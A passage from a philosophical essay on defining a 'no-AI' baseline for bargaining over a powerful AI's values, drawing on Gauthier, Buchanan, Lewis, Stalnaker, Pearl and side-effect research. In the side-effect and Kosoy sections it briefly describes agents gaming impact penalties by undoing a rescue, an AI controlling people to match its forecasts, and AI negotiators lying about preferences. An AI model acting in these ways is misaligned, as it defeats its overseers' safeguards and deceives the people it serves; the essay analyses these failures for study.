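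In another respect, the no-AI floor protects Ben better than Gauthier's proviso would. Torek imagines food falling from the sky and bouncing off someone's head. If that person were absent, the food would land on the ground and someone else would eat it, so a neighbor who takes it gains nothing from the person's presence and does not violate the proviso. An AI's owner who covered Ben's fields with solar panels could use the same defense, since the land would have been available if Ben had never existed. This defense fails under the no-AI floor because Ben is worse off than he would be without AI.

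The floor is stricter because it drops the condition about the other party's gain. Gauthier thought a simple ban on worsening other people's situations was too strong, since people can sometimes avoid harming others only by accepting harm themselves. He allowed harm in such cases but required people to keep it as small as they could. In an emergency, a country might be able to stop a hostile AI only by building a powerful AI that leaves some bystanders worse off than in a world without AI. Gauthier's proviso could permit this, but a strict floor would not.

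The comparison also raises the question of who owns the AI. Gauthier based rights on each person's own physical and mental abilities, which they could use even if everybody else were absent. A technology that thousands of people built from centuries of shared knowledge is not one person's ability, so his theory gives nobody in particular a claim to its benefits. A company that had built the AI might disagree and compare itself to Nozick's medical researcher, who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick thought this researcher wronged nobody, because other people were no worse off than before the drug existed. On that view, the company would owe nobody more than the floor. The value bargain assumes instead that everyone has some claim to what the AI can produce.

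According to Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, the political philosopher John Rawls objected to estimating "how much better off each is than they would have been" outside society. His objection has less force against a no-AI baseline, because people lived without advanced AI for all of recorded history, whereas nobody knows what a particular person would be like without any society. The estimate would still become harder the longer people had lived with advanced AI.

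### Injustice in the baseline

The main objection to a no-AI baseline is that it preserves existing injustice. The baseline is factual, meaning that it includes whatever people would have had, regardless of how they got it. Suppose Ana lives on land that her grandparents took by force from Ben's grandparents, and she would have kept it if nobody had built advanced AI. Under this baseline, the AI may not return the land to Ben unless Ana receives something she values at least as much. Ben is entitled only to what he would have had without the land.

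Slavery is the extreme case, because a slaveholder could insist on compensation for freeing people, while the enslaved would be guaranteed nothing better than slavery. In 1833, the British Parliament voted £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. A rich enough AI might easily pay such compensation, but money would not compensate a slaveholder who cared more about domination. Under Buchanan's theory, a bargain can even create arrangements like slavery. According to Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019), he considered it conceptually possible that people would give up their "personhood" in return for less fighting.

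An obvious remedy is to correct the baseline to what each person would have had without AI and without the injustice. Gauthier corrects his starting point in this way by leaving out gains from force. The usual reply is that correcting the baseline presupposes the values the bargain was meant to find. Arneson describes people who are horrified by a state that does not provide decent opportunities for the poor, and others who are horrified by a state that takes property to do so. They would correct a rich person's baseline in opposite directions. The designer would need a theory of justice to choose between them, and one reason for holding a bargain was to avoid that choice.

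Gauthier's critics made a similar complaint about his theory. Lehning compares the rights and talents of Gauthier's bargainers to a knapsack that they bring to the negotiation without having bargained over its contents. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, concludes that Gauthier's moral standards are an input to the theory rather than its outcome. Gauthier accepted that rights come before the agreement, but he defended his starting point as "in no way arbitrary" because people naturally use their own abilities to get what they want.

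Even people who accept Gauthier's proviso can disagree about who has wronged whom. Gauthier argued that a farmer who grows crops on unowned land is entitled to compensation from anyone who takes them. Torek disagrees when the farmer has occupied the best land and left a neighbor with worse. Without the farmer, the neighbor would have had the better land, so Torek thinks the neighbor may take enough of the harvest to make up for the loss without compensating the farmer.

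Lehning proposed that people should first agree on their initial rights and then bargain from there. But the first agreement needs a disagreement point too, so the same difficulty arises. If that point is factual, Ana can use the advantage from her grandparents' conquest when bargaining over whether the conquest should count.

Buchanan gave the best-known defense of starting from the facts. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he insisted that "We start from here" because existing rights are the only ones that exist. He denied that he was defending the status quo, since almost everyone would prefer some other arrangement and the question is how to get there. His reasoning depends on the starting point being real, so it does not carry over well to a no-AI baseline. Once advanced AI exists, a world without it is as imaginary as a world without conquest.

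The reply about presupposing values is convincing against a complete correction, which would require agreement on most of political philosophy, but it does not show that the factual baseline is neutral. A designer who lets Ana count stolen land has also made a moral judgment, and Ben has no more reason to accept it than Ana has to accept its opposite. A limited correction seems better than either extreme. It could cancel gains from a few wrongs that nearly every moral tradition condemns, such as slavery and torture, and leave other holdings as they are. Some slaveholders would object, but so would the people they enslaved if the baseline were left uncorrected.

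The argument from premises 1 to 3 does not provide such a correction. It limits what the builders of an AI may do to people, and an AI that leaves an enslaved person in slavery has not made that person worse off. The argument does not address whether someone with the power to free them must do so.

### The argument from political support

Dalrymple also had a practical reason for seeking Pareto improvements, since his plan needs engineers and governments to cooperate willingly. Governments would have to negotiate the AI's objectives internationally, enforce nearly worldwide limits on computing power, and monitor compliance. A government that expected the project to leave its citizens worse off could refuse, or join and quietly work against the others.

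A promise that nobody will lose compared with a world without AI should help persuade governments to cooperate, but they may care more about what will happen if they refuse. In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) similarly argues against Gauthier that people should compare an agreement with what would happen if they failed to agree, not with what would have happened if they had never met. For governments in an AI race, failing to agree might mean that the race continues.

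Suppose two countries would each have 40 in a world without AI. If the race continues, the leading country expects 60 and the other expects 10. The leader would reject an agreement that gives it 45, although that is better than no AI, and the other country would accept one that gives it 20, although that is worse than no AI. Guaranteeing each country what it would have without AI is therefore not enough to win the leader's support and is more than the other country needs.

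Buchanan described a similar situation. Two people who would have 10 and 2 units in anarchy agree to disarm, which gives them 15 and 7. Later, the stronger one comes to believe that anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. He may then accept a new division of 13 and 9, giving up 2 units to keep the agreement from collapsing.

The no-AI guarantee could still be useful when governments cannot predict who would win a race, because each could see it as protection against losing. It is also simpler to explain than a share calculated from forecasts of a conflict, and it gives engineers a reason to believe that they are not building a weapon against their own country.

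The practical argument gives developers little reason to protect people who cannot obstruct the project. Steve has no chips to withhold and no vote on the AI's goals, so a developer who cared only about political support could ignore him. Only the moral argument gives Steve a claim to the same guarantee that a government would get.

Political support also affects the choice between a factual and a corrected baseline. A government that holds conquered territory is unlikely to help build an AI that would return the territory, so Dalrymple's reasoning favors the factual baseline wherever the beneficiaries of past injustice are powerful. But the victims of that injustice may include engineers and officials whose cooperation the project needs. Gauthier's remark about seized labor applies to them as well, because they might agree for lack of any choice and then hide their goals.

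## Specifying a world in which advanced AI was never built

To calculate a no-AI baseline, a designer needs to know how every person would fare in a world where advanced AI was never built. Dalrymple described that world only as one with "no superintelligence". This leaves at least five choices open: which technology to remove, when the imagined world departs from actual history, why nobody builds the technology there, how long the world stays without it, and how far into the future outcomes count.

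Each choice raises some people's baselines and lowers others'. The examples below use invented numbers. As before, the AI can bring about any pair of utilities that sums to at most 100. The baseline is also the disagreement point, except where it serves as a floor.

### What to remove

The narrowest option removes only the AI whose values the bargain will determine, and leaves people with whatever a competitor builds next. A designer could instead remove only superintelligence, all AI more advanced than today's, or today's models as well.

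Suppose Elena is a translator who has lost most of her clients to chatbots, and Farid owns a company that sells software built on those chatbots. Stronger AI would take the rest of Elena's work and make Farid richer.

| What the designer removes | Baseline (Elena, Farid) | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence only | (10, 50) | (30, 70) |
| All AI more advanced than today's | (25, 35) | (45, 55) |
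| Today's models too | (40, 20) | (60, 40) |

Elena's share doubles between the first row and the last, even though the AI could do the same things for her in both. If the baseline only set a minimum for each person, all three versions would allow an equal split.

None of these categories has a precise boundary. Machine translation and spam filters are older than chatbots and use related methods, so a designer who removes today's models has to decide whether to remove them too. Superintelligence also needs a threshold, because a system could be better than any human at mathematics and still be bad at running a company. A high threshold would leave very powerful AI in the baseline world, so someone who lost a career to that AI would be guaranteed only the life they had afterward.

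### The branch point

The branch point is the moment when the imagined world departs from actual history, which the two worlds share until then. A branch point in 2015 comes before nearly all the uses of AI that people now rely on. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, started only in December of that year. ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of whom paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Even two branch points within 2026 can therefore give many people different baselines.

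The date at which the world branches matters because jobs, fortunes and scientific results already depend on AI. If it branches in 2015, Elena still has her clients and Farid is a salaried programmer, but if it branches in December 2026, she has lost them and he owns the company. A late branch point also keeps whatever people had learned with AI's help by then, such as the roughly 200 million protein structures predicted with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A patient whose medicine came from one of those predictions would have it in the 2026 version but might not in the 2015 version.

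The difference is largest for people who owe their lives to AI. Suppose that in 2024 an AI system noticed a tumor that Grace's doctor had missed. If the branch point is in 2015, she dies of the tumor, and an AI could meet her floor by giving her almost any life she prefers to an early death. If it is in 2026, she is alive and healthy, so she can demand much more.

The choice matters more in some countries than in others. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that 27.5 percent of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in developing countries. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that these figures count anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so they are only a rough guide to how much people depend on AI.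 Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts as much as Farid. Elena lost her clients to AI, but she would not be counted if she had never used it herself.

Another problem with an early branch point is that many people alive today would not exist in the baseline world. Small changes in when people meet and have children lead to different children being born, and more than a billion children have been born since 2015. These children would still take part in the bargain if it covered the "currently existing humans" whose wishes Arbital describes as the starting point for coherent extrapolated volition. But there is no fact about how well a child fares in a world where that child was never born. A designer could give these children the baseline of a typical child, assign never existing a utility of 0, or stipulate that the same people are born. A later branch point affects fewer people.

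A branch point in the future would avoid the problem almost entirely, but it would encourage people to seize wealth and territory before then. A fixed date shortly before the designer announces the rule seems a reasonable compromise, since nobody could change their position in response and there would be little history to reconstruct. Elena could still object that AI had already taken her clients by that date.

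The effect of the branch point also depends on what is removed. If the world branches in December 2026 and loses today's models too, the models suddenly stop working and Farid's company fails, perhaps leaving him with debts. He would be worse off than if he had never started it.

### Why nobody builds it

Something has to explain why the imagined world has no advanced AI. Governments might ban it by treaty, there might be a technical barrier that nobody can overcome, or every attempt might fail for no known reason.

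Governments would have to enforce a treaty by tracking computer chips, inspecting data centers and punishing anyone who cheated, possibly by force. Enforcement would probably have to be stricter after a branch point in 2026 than after one in 2015, because by 2026 many more people know how to build powerful models and own the equipment to do it. A technical barrier would need no enforcement. If making models larger stopped improving them, investors would lose money and engineers would move to other work, but governments would have no reason to inspect data centers.

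Suppose Ines is a journalist in an authoritarian country and Hugo works for the agency that would enforce a treaty against advanced AI there. If a technical barrier had prevented advanced AI, their baseline would be (30, 30) and the Nash solution (50, 50). If the treaty had prevented it, the government would have used the agency's powers to read Ines's messages, and Hugo would have been promoted. Their baseline would then be (15, 45) and the solution (35, 65), so Ines would lose 15 points because of policing that never took place.

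A floor does not avoid this problem. With the treaty as the baseline, an AI could put Ines under the same surveillance and leave her at 15 without violating her guarantee. Using a technical barrier as the baseline instead would raise her floor to 30 and rule out that outcome.

A treaty could also raise some baselines. Governments that had learned to verify a ban on AI might use the same methods to verify cuts in nuclear weapons, which would benefit people living near likely targets.

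The politics would be different again if attempts to build advanced AI failed for no known reason, because nobody would know that the next attempt would fail too. Governments would have reason to keep racing, and one might even bomb a rival's data center to stop it from succeeding, although the rival would have failed anyway. The baseline therefore depends on what people in the imagined world believe about AI as well as on whether it works.

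### How long the world stays without it

"Never" suggests that the imagined world stays without advanced AI forever. But a designer might consider a long delay more realistic, since a treaty against building advanced AI could collapse after 20 years.

Suppose that Lina is 15 and Jonas is 75. Let $n_i$ be the utility of a life entirely without advanced AI for person $i$, let $a_i$ be the utility of living with the AI that eventually arrives, and let $\lambda_i$ be the share of what the person cares about that comes after its arrival. A simple estimate of the baseline is

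$$b_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,n_i + \lambda_i\,a_i$$

Lina and Jonas both have $n_i = 20$. If the world never gets advanced AI, their baseline is (20, 20) and the Nash solution is (50, 50). If a beneficial AI arrives after 20 years, Lina might have $\lambda = 0.7$ and $a = 80$, which gives her a baseline of 62. Jonas does not expect to live that long and cares only about his own lifetime, so his baseline remains 20. The solution becomes (71, 29). If the later AI is harmful and $a = 0$ for Lina, her baseline falls to 6 and the solution is (43, 57).

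A temporary absence therefore makes the baseline depend on what the later AI values. If that AI's designers also use a value bargain, they need another baseline, which may contain a still later AI. Permanent absence avoids this regress and is the natural meaning of "never". But a treaty can't easily explain permanent absence, since governments would have to enforce the ban indefinitely. A technical barrier explains it more easily.

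### How far ahead to count

An AI project could make life worse for some years before making it better. Suppose everyone would get 10 units of utility a year without AI. With the project, they would get 6 a year for the first ten years and 15 a year after that. Compared with no AI, they would lose 40 units in the first ten years and then gain 5 a year, so the project would break even after 18 years. It would therefore fail a floor that counted outcomes over 15 years but pass one that counted them over 20.

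The longer period favors Lina. Over the next 60 years she would get 810 units with AI and 600 without. Jonas expects to live another 12 years and would get 90 units with AI and 120 without over that time.

Looking further ahead also brings in dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war. If a world without advanced AI had a 0.2 percent chance each year of a civilization-ending catastrophe, its chance of surviving would be about 98 percent over 10 years, 82 percent over a century and 14 percent over a thousand years. Unlike someone who cares only about the next decade, someone who cares mainly about distant descendants would then have a low baseline and might accept a fairly risky AI that improved those descendants' chances.

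When the floor uses each person's own ranking, people's preferences can determine how far ahead to count. If Jonas would accept a loss for his granddaughter's sake, his utility already includes her future. The AI would still have to forecast the no-AI world as far ahead as the most farsighted participant cares about. If the floor is based on well-being instead, its designer has to decide whether a later gain can make up for a loss now, and whether only the person's own lifetime matters.

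Four things to remove, two branch points, three explanations, two durations and three time limits give 144 combinations. Some are incoherent, but a designer would still need a way to choose among the rest. The designer could use three tools that philosophers and computer scientists have developed for judging what would have happened if something had been different.

### Lewis's closest worlds

"If nobody had built advanced AI, Elena would still be a translator" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen under a hypothetical condition. The philosopher David Lewis evaluated such statements by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Roughly, the statement is true if Elena is a translator in all the worlds without advanced AI that are most similar to the actual one.

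Lewis first measured closeness by overall similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a powerful objection from Kit Fine. If President Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would plausibly have been a nuclear war. But a world where a short circuit stops the missiles is much more similar to ours than one destroyed by war, so Lewis's account wrongly implied that there would have been no war. The same problem arises for AI. The most similar world without it might be one where other inventions gave everyone nearly the same jobs and wealth as they have now, so the baseline would hardly differ from the present.

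In 1979 Lewis replaced overall similarity with a ranked list of priorities:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep as much of history as possible exactly the same.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of those laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

For Nixon's button, this means keeping history the same until just before Nixon presses it, allowing one tiny violation of natural law that makes him do so, and then letting events run normally. An accidental short circuit would require a second violation and would make events match actual history only approximately.

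For AI, the second priority favors a late branch point, because more of history stays the same. But by late 2026 many companies and governments are working on AI, and stopping them all would take many small violations of the laws of nature, which together could amount to the large, widespread kind that Lewis ranked as worst. An earlier change, such as a different decision by one political leader that eventually led to a treaty, would interfere less with those laws. Lewis's list does not determine how much earlier the change should come, or when many small violations count as a large one.

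Lewis's priorities also tend to favor worlds where political enforcement, rather than a technical barrier, explains AI's absence. A treaty can result from one changed decision, but a technical barrier would contradict the laws of nature if those laws allow advanced AI. The worlds with political enforcement are the ones that gave Ines a low baseline.

Chance events cause a different problem. If someone refuses to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, people naturally say, "If you had bet heads, you would have won," which assumes that the coin would have landed the same way. The encyclopedia notes that this conflicts with Lewis's fourth priority and that Lewis admitted not knowing what to make of such cases. Now suppose Marta won a lottery in 2024 and the baseline world branches off in 2015. If the draw comes out the same way, her baseline includes the prize. If the draw happens afresh, she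 almost certainly loses. Marta has a reasonable case for keeping the prize because advanced AI had nothing to do with the result, but Lewis's list does not support her case.

In ordinary conversation, the context usually shows which facts to keep the same. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the example of Caesar commanding in the Korean War. Someone discussing Caesar's brutality might say he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his weapons might say he would have used catapults. People bargaining over an AI's values have no such shared context, and they have something to gain from the choice of which facts to keep. Elena would want to talk about the job market before chatbots, and Farid about his company as it is now.

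### Stalnaker's selection function

Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) begins with a procedure for judging a counterfactual. You add the condition to your beliefs, make whatever adjustments are necessary to keep them consistent, and check whether the conclusion follows. You can usually adjust them in more than one way. Someone who supposes that nobody built advanced AI has to give up the belief that ChatGPT has a billion users, and also at least one of the beliefs that researchers tried to build such a system, that governments let them, and that their methods work.

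Stalnaker turned this into a formal theory with a selection function, which takes a condition and the actual world and picks out exactly one world where the condition is true. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest. If $w$ is the actual world and $f$ is the selection function, person $i$'s baseline is

$$b_i = u_i\big(f(\text{nobody builds advanced AI},\, w)\big)$$

Stalnaker's selection function picks a single world, which gives the one number per person that a bargaining rule requires. The selected world must differ minimally from the actual one, with changes that do "the least violence to the correct description and explanation of the actual world". One of his formal conditions is that if the supposed condition is already true, the function must select the actual world. As long as nobody has built superintelligence, a designer who asks how people would be doing now without it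 must therefore use their actual lives.

Another of Stalnaker's conditions prevents a designer from changing the imagined world to suit the purpose. Suppose the world selected for "nobody builds superintelligence" is one where governments have banned it, and the world selected for "governments ban superintelligence" is one where nobody builds it. The condition requires these to be the same world, so a designer could not assume a mild ban when calculating baselines and a harsh one when discussing what a ban would be like.

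Many selection functions satisfy all the formal conditions. Stalnaker did not expect any set of formal rules to narrow them down to one, and left the choice to what he called pragmatic considerations. A function that always selected a world with a treaty could be just as consistent as one that always selected a world with a technical barrier. The theory therefore guarantees a single baseline world only after someone has chosen the function, which includes choosing what to remove, the branch point, the explanation and the duration. How far ahead to count is a separate decision about how to evaluate the selected world.

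### Pearl's interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents cause and effect with a model made of variables and equations. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one disconnects it from its usual causes, sets it to the new value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Pearl writes this operation as $do(X = x)$.

A very small model shows how this would work for AI. In this model, companies build advanced AI if they have investment and there is no ban. A ban leads to surveillance, and Elena keeps her clients if there is no advanced AI.

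| | Ban | Advanced AI | Surveillance | Elena keeps her clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | No | Yes | No | No |
| Set advanced AI to absent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Impose a ban | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Setting the AI variable to absent does not change the ban variable, so Ines escapes the surveillance. Imposing a ban changes a cause of AI, and the equations then produce the ban's other effects, including the surveillance.

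Epidemiologists have argued over this distinction in research on obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected that obesity's effect on mortality is undefined until researchers say how people's weight would change, since exercise and liposuction could affect health differently even if they led to the same weight. In a passage that *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes, they called the result of simply assigning someone a weight "too vague a concept". By the same reasoning, a no-AI baseline would be undefined until the designer explained why nobody builds AI.

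Pearl (2018) replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that $do(X = x)$ refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention that does not depend on how the change comes about. Researchers who care about the method can define a separate operation that specifies it. Pearl (2019) added in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* that if a real intervention has a greater effect than predicted for the ideal one, the difference must come from side effects. On this view, the surveillance of Ines would be a side effect of the treaty, not an effect of living without AI.

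The two sides need not disagree about every person. Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, compared the effect of setting a condition such as obesity directly with the effect of changing its causes. In the small model above, the ban affects Elena's work only by preventing AI, so both interventions give the same result for her, but they give different results for Ines. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a related proposal for clinical trials. If several treatments that reduce weight in different ways lead to similar improvements in health, the weight loss itself probably caused the improvements. A designer could similarly calculate each person's baseline three times, with AI prevented by a treaty, a technical barrier or an unexplained failure. If the three results were close, the reason AI was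 never built would not matter for that person.

Where they differ, the choice should depend on why we want a baseline. The moral argument for the floor concerns what AI does to people, so Pearl's neutral intervention suits it. Ines should not get a weaker guarantee because of a police force that the AI's builders never created and she never lived under. The argument from political support is different, because a government deciding whether to join an AI project may have a real treaty as its alternative and would want to know how that treaty would work.

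Pearl's approach is harder to apply to AI than to obesity. He imagines nature changing the amount of fat in a muscle and letting the body respond as it always has. Investors and governments, unlike a muscle, would look for an explanation of the change. In the small model, investment continues after the designer sets AI to absent, so companies keep paying for research that never succeeds. The failure is again unexplained, and racing might continue. To avoid that, the designer could also set people's beliefs, for example by having everyone accept that advanced AI is impossible. But that is another intervention, and the designer would also have to decide what people would do with the money and talent they now spend on AI.

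A designer who describes the world without advanced AI as having "a treaty or a technical barrier" does not get a single answer either. Pearl notes that, without further assumptions, a partly specified action, such as painting a wall red or blue, produces a range of values. For Ines, the range would be 15 to 30.

The model also does not determine which systems count as advanced AI, or when to intervene. If the designer set AI to absent only in 2026, companies could still build it in 2027, so the designer has to repeat the intervention for every year the world is meant to stay without it. If the interventions begin in 2015, the model needs equations for everything that AI has influenced since then, including Farid's company, Grace's diagnosis and the births of more than a billion children.

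## How it differs from an idle AI, an unaligned AI and the present day

The no-AI baseline is easy to confuse with three others. One assumes that the AI exists but does nothing, another that an unaligned AI kills everyone, and the third that people stay as they are today. Any of the four can serve as a floor or a disagreement point, but what a person is guaranteed can differ greatly depending on which one is used.

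### An AI that exists but does nothing

Under a no-action baseline, each person gets what they would have if somebody built the AI and it then did nothing. Using this baseline as a floor guarantees that the AI's actions leave nobody worse off than if it had done nothing.

A world with an idle AI differs from a world without advanced AI in two ways. First, one idle AI does not stop other companies from building theirs, so Elena, the translator, could still lose her remaining clients to a competitor's system. Second, an idle AI can affect people just by existing. Suppose that Omar lives near a border and that, without advanced AI, a neighboring country would invade and torture him in a prison camp. If his government has a superintelligent AI, the neighbor may call off the invasion because it doesn't know that the AI will never act. Omar would then be much better off under the no-action baseline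 than under the no-AI baseline.

Research on limiting an AI's impact also distinguishes between an absent AI and an idle one. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used as their baseline a world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. They imagined sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI would then try to keep the world close to how it would have been had the gas blocked the signal. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that later work used a slightly different baseline, in which the AI is present but takes no action, and that its mere presence can influence its surroundings.

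Even a blocked signal does not produce a world without advanced AI, because the computers are still there and, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, the designers would probably just try again. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on, which would limit its visible effects to those of its decisions. One of their impact measures is how much the AI matters to a wide range of possible human preferences, excluding preferences about whether the AI is on. A value bargain that uses people's own rankings cannot so easily exclude such preferences, which include Carla's preference that the AI had never existed.

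### Three baselines from research on side effects

The most detailed work on no-action baselines comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an AI agent by rewarding it for what it does. An agent that gets a reward only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. To discourage such side effects, researchers subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta \, d(s, s')$$

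Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the current state of the world, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the world has departed from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three choices of $s'$ in small grid worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In the test of this baseline, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square. But once the person eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

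The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after collecting the reward the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, which researchers call offsetting.

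The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized once for moving the vase and has no further reason to undo the rescue.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents for 10,000 rounds and scored them from 0 for the unwanted behavior to 1 for the best possible behavior. With the starting-state baseline, agents scored 0 on the sushi test under two of the three ways of measuring departure, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8. With the inaction baseline, agents scored 0 on the vase test under several penalties, while agents with no penalty scored 0.98. A penalty with the wrong baseline was therefore worse than none. Agents with the stepwise baseline did well on both tests.

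The weakness of the stepwise inaction baseline is that doing nothing can be disastrous once an agent is in the middle of something. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it stopped acting at any moment, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which is minor compared with a crash. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, added the case of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward, so the agent has no reason to close it. They switched to recommending a baseline that runs from the start, as the plain inaction baseline does.

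Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new baseline that would make an agent close the door without making it put the rescued vase back on the belt. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still used the stepwise version, because it does not penalize an agent repeatedly for one action. Work on agents built from language models has mostly taken a different approach. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have usually evaluated these agents by looking for unrequested changes, for example in tests where a language model imitates the real tools. That paper instead trains agents on examples of actions they must not take.

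These results matter for a value bargain because people would come to depend on a powerful AI. Suppose Ben would have 40 without advanced AI. The AI takes over the hospitals, the doctors find other work, and Ben would have only 5 if the AI stopped now. A stepwise floor would let the AI reduce him to 5, while a no-AI floor would still protect him at 40. A floor carries less risk of offsetting because it forbids only losses. If an AI saves a patient who would have died without it, a floor gives it no reason to undo the rescue, whereas a penalty on every departure from the no-AI world would.

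Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* suggests penalizing plans for diverging from a status quo in which "no powerful AI systems take any actions". Because every powerful AI is idle in that status quo, it is closer to the no-AI baseline than one in which a single system is idle. But the penalty is meant to keep an AI from seizing more control than its task needs, and it counts improvements as divergence along with harm. Dalrymple saw that the penalty alone could backfire, because the AI might control people to make them behave as forecast. The proposed remedy was to have the AI assume that it can't predict human behavior well, so that leaving people alone is the best way to limit the largest possible divergence.

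A commenter asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, since almost anything an AI does has knock-on effects. Armstrong and Levinstein had discussed an AI that gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, after which the voter swings a very close election. They argued that this should not count as a large impact, because many other small events could have had the same effect, so they preferred to compare probabilities in advance. Similarly, a no-AI floor that protected only people's prospects would give the losing candidate no grounds for complaint.

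### An unaligned AI that kills everyone

In a 2021 online discussion, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a bargain among everyone alive when a powerful AI is launched, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. She considered this a natural choice, assuming that an unaligned AI will kill everyone if nobody builds an aligned one. Like the no-AI baseline, her disagreement point has no aligned AI, but it does include an advanced, unaligned one.

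Used this way, the baseline guarantees that nobody gets an outcome they consider worse than everyone dying. This is usually a much weaker guarantee than the no-AI baseline provides. An AI could keep humanity alive in slums and give everything else to its owners, and most people would still prefer that to extinction. The guarantee is weaker still for people who love somebody. A mother might accept years of misery if the alternative were that she and her children all died, so an outcome could satisfy the guarantee and still be worse for her than her own death.

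The guarantee does exclude the worst threats. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes an AI that ignores human preferences from a malicious one, and compares the first to people who cut down a rainforest without meaning to hurt the animals. A malicious AI could do far worse than kill people. Guaranteeing everyone an outcome at least as good as death rules out the hell that Yudkowsky's fanatics wanted. This guarantee can even be better than the no-AI baseline for someone like Omar, who would rather die than live through what awaits him without AI.

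Kosoy's fallback has some advantages. An AI can certainly match it for everyone at once, which may not be true of the no-AI baseline. It also gives no weight to land or money, since nobody keeps them after extinction. But some people mind extinction more than others. Suppose Lina, who is 15, and Jonas, who is 75, can share 100 points, and extinction is worth 0 to her and 10 to him. The Nash solution gives her 45 and him 55, because he has less to lose.

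The choice of bargaining rule matters a great deal from this starting point. Kosoy hoped to secure at least a private utopia for each person, as isolated from other people's as they wanted. She thought the Nash solution might deny this to infamous people whom millions want to see suffer. Suppose that a million people hate Viktor. Put everyone's death at 0 and the best life the AI could give a person at 1. If Viktor's utility is $v$, let each of the others have $1 - 0.1v$, because his happiness spoils a little of theirs. Nash's rule maximizes

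$$v\,(1 - 0.1v)^{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is largest when $v$ is about 0.00001. Viktor ends up barely better off than dead so that each of the others can be slightly happier. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so $v = 1 - 0.1v$, and everyone, including Viktor, gets about 0.91.

Kosoy preferred the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule because it in effect maximizes the smallest share that anyone receives. She worried that it might work badly when people's largest possible payoffs differ enormously. Suppose that 99 people are fully satisfied with one unit of resources each, while Greta's satisfaction keeps rising until she owns all 100 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible payoff, so Greta gets about 50 units and the others get about half a unit each. Nash's rule would give everyone one unit.

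She also worried that some people might be "utterly insane". If even one person would rather see everyone die than accept any outcome the others could tolerate, the acceptable set is empty and there is nothing to bargain over. Kosoy suggested filtering out such outliers, and later proposed a way of discounting nosy preferences that would make filtering less necessary. Another participant thought that a group including everyone on Earth was almost certain to contain such people, and saw no principled way to decide whom to exclude. A filter might also exclude altruists who fear that the future will contain terrible suffering and would risk extinction to prevent it.

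Lying is another problem. Kosoy imagined giving each person an AI lawyer to argue for them, so that skilled negotiators would have no advantage. A critic replied that a lawyer could falsely claim that its client considers a mediocre outcome worse than death, to force a better one. If enough lawyers did this, no acceptable outcome would remain and everyone would die. Kosoy agreed that her solution was not very satisfactory and mentioned lie detectors and data from before people had a reason to lie. The no-AI baseline would probably make lying easier, because almost anyone could plausibly exaggerate how well they would have done without AI, while a claim that a comfortable life is worse than death is hard to believe.

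The case for Kosoy's baseline also depends on whether governments can be expected to agree on a lasting ban on advanced AI. Someone who expects them to has no reason to treat extinction as the result of disagreement, and would choose something closer to the no-AI baseline. That baseline will seem generous to anyone who thinks a ban is hopeless, because it guarantees people a world they could never have had.

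### The present, frozen

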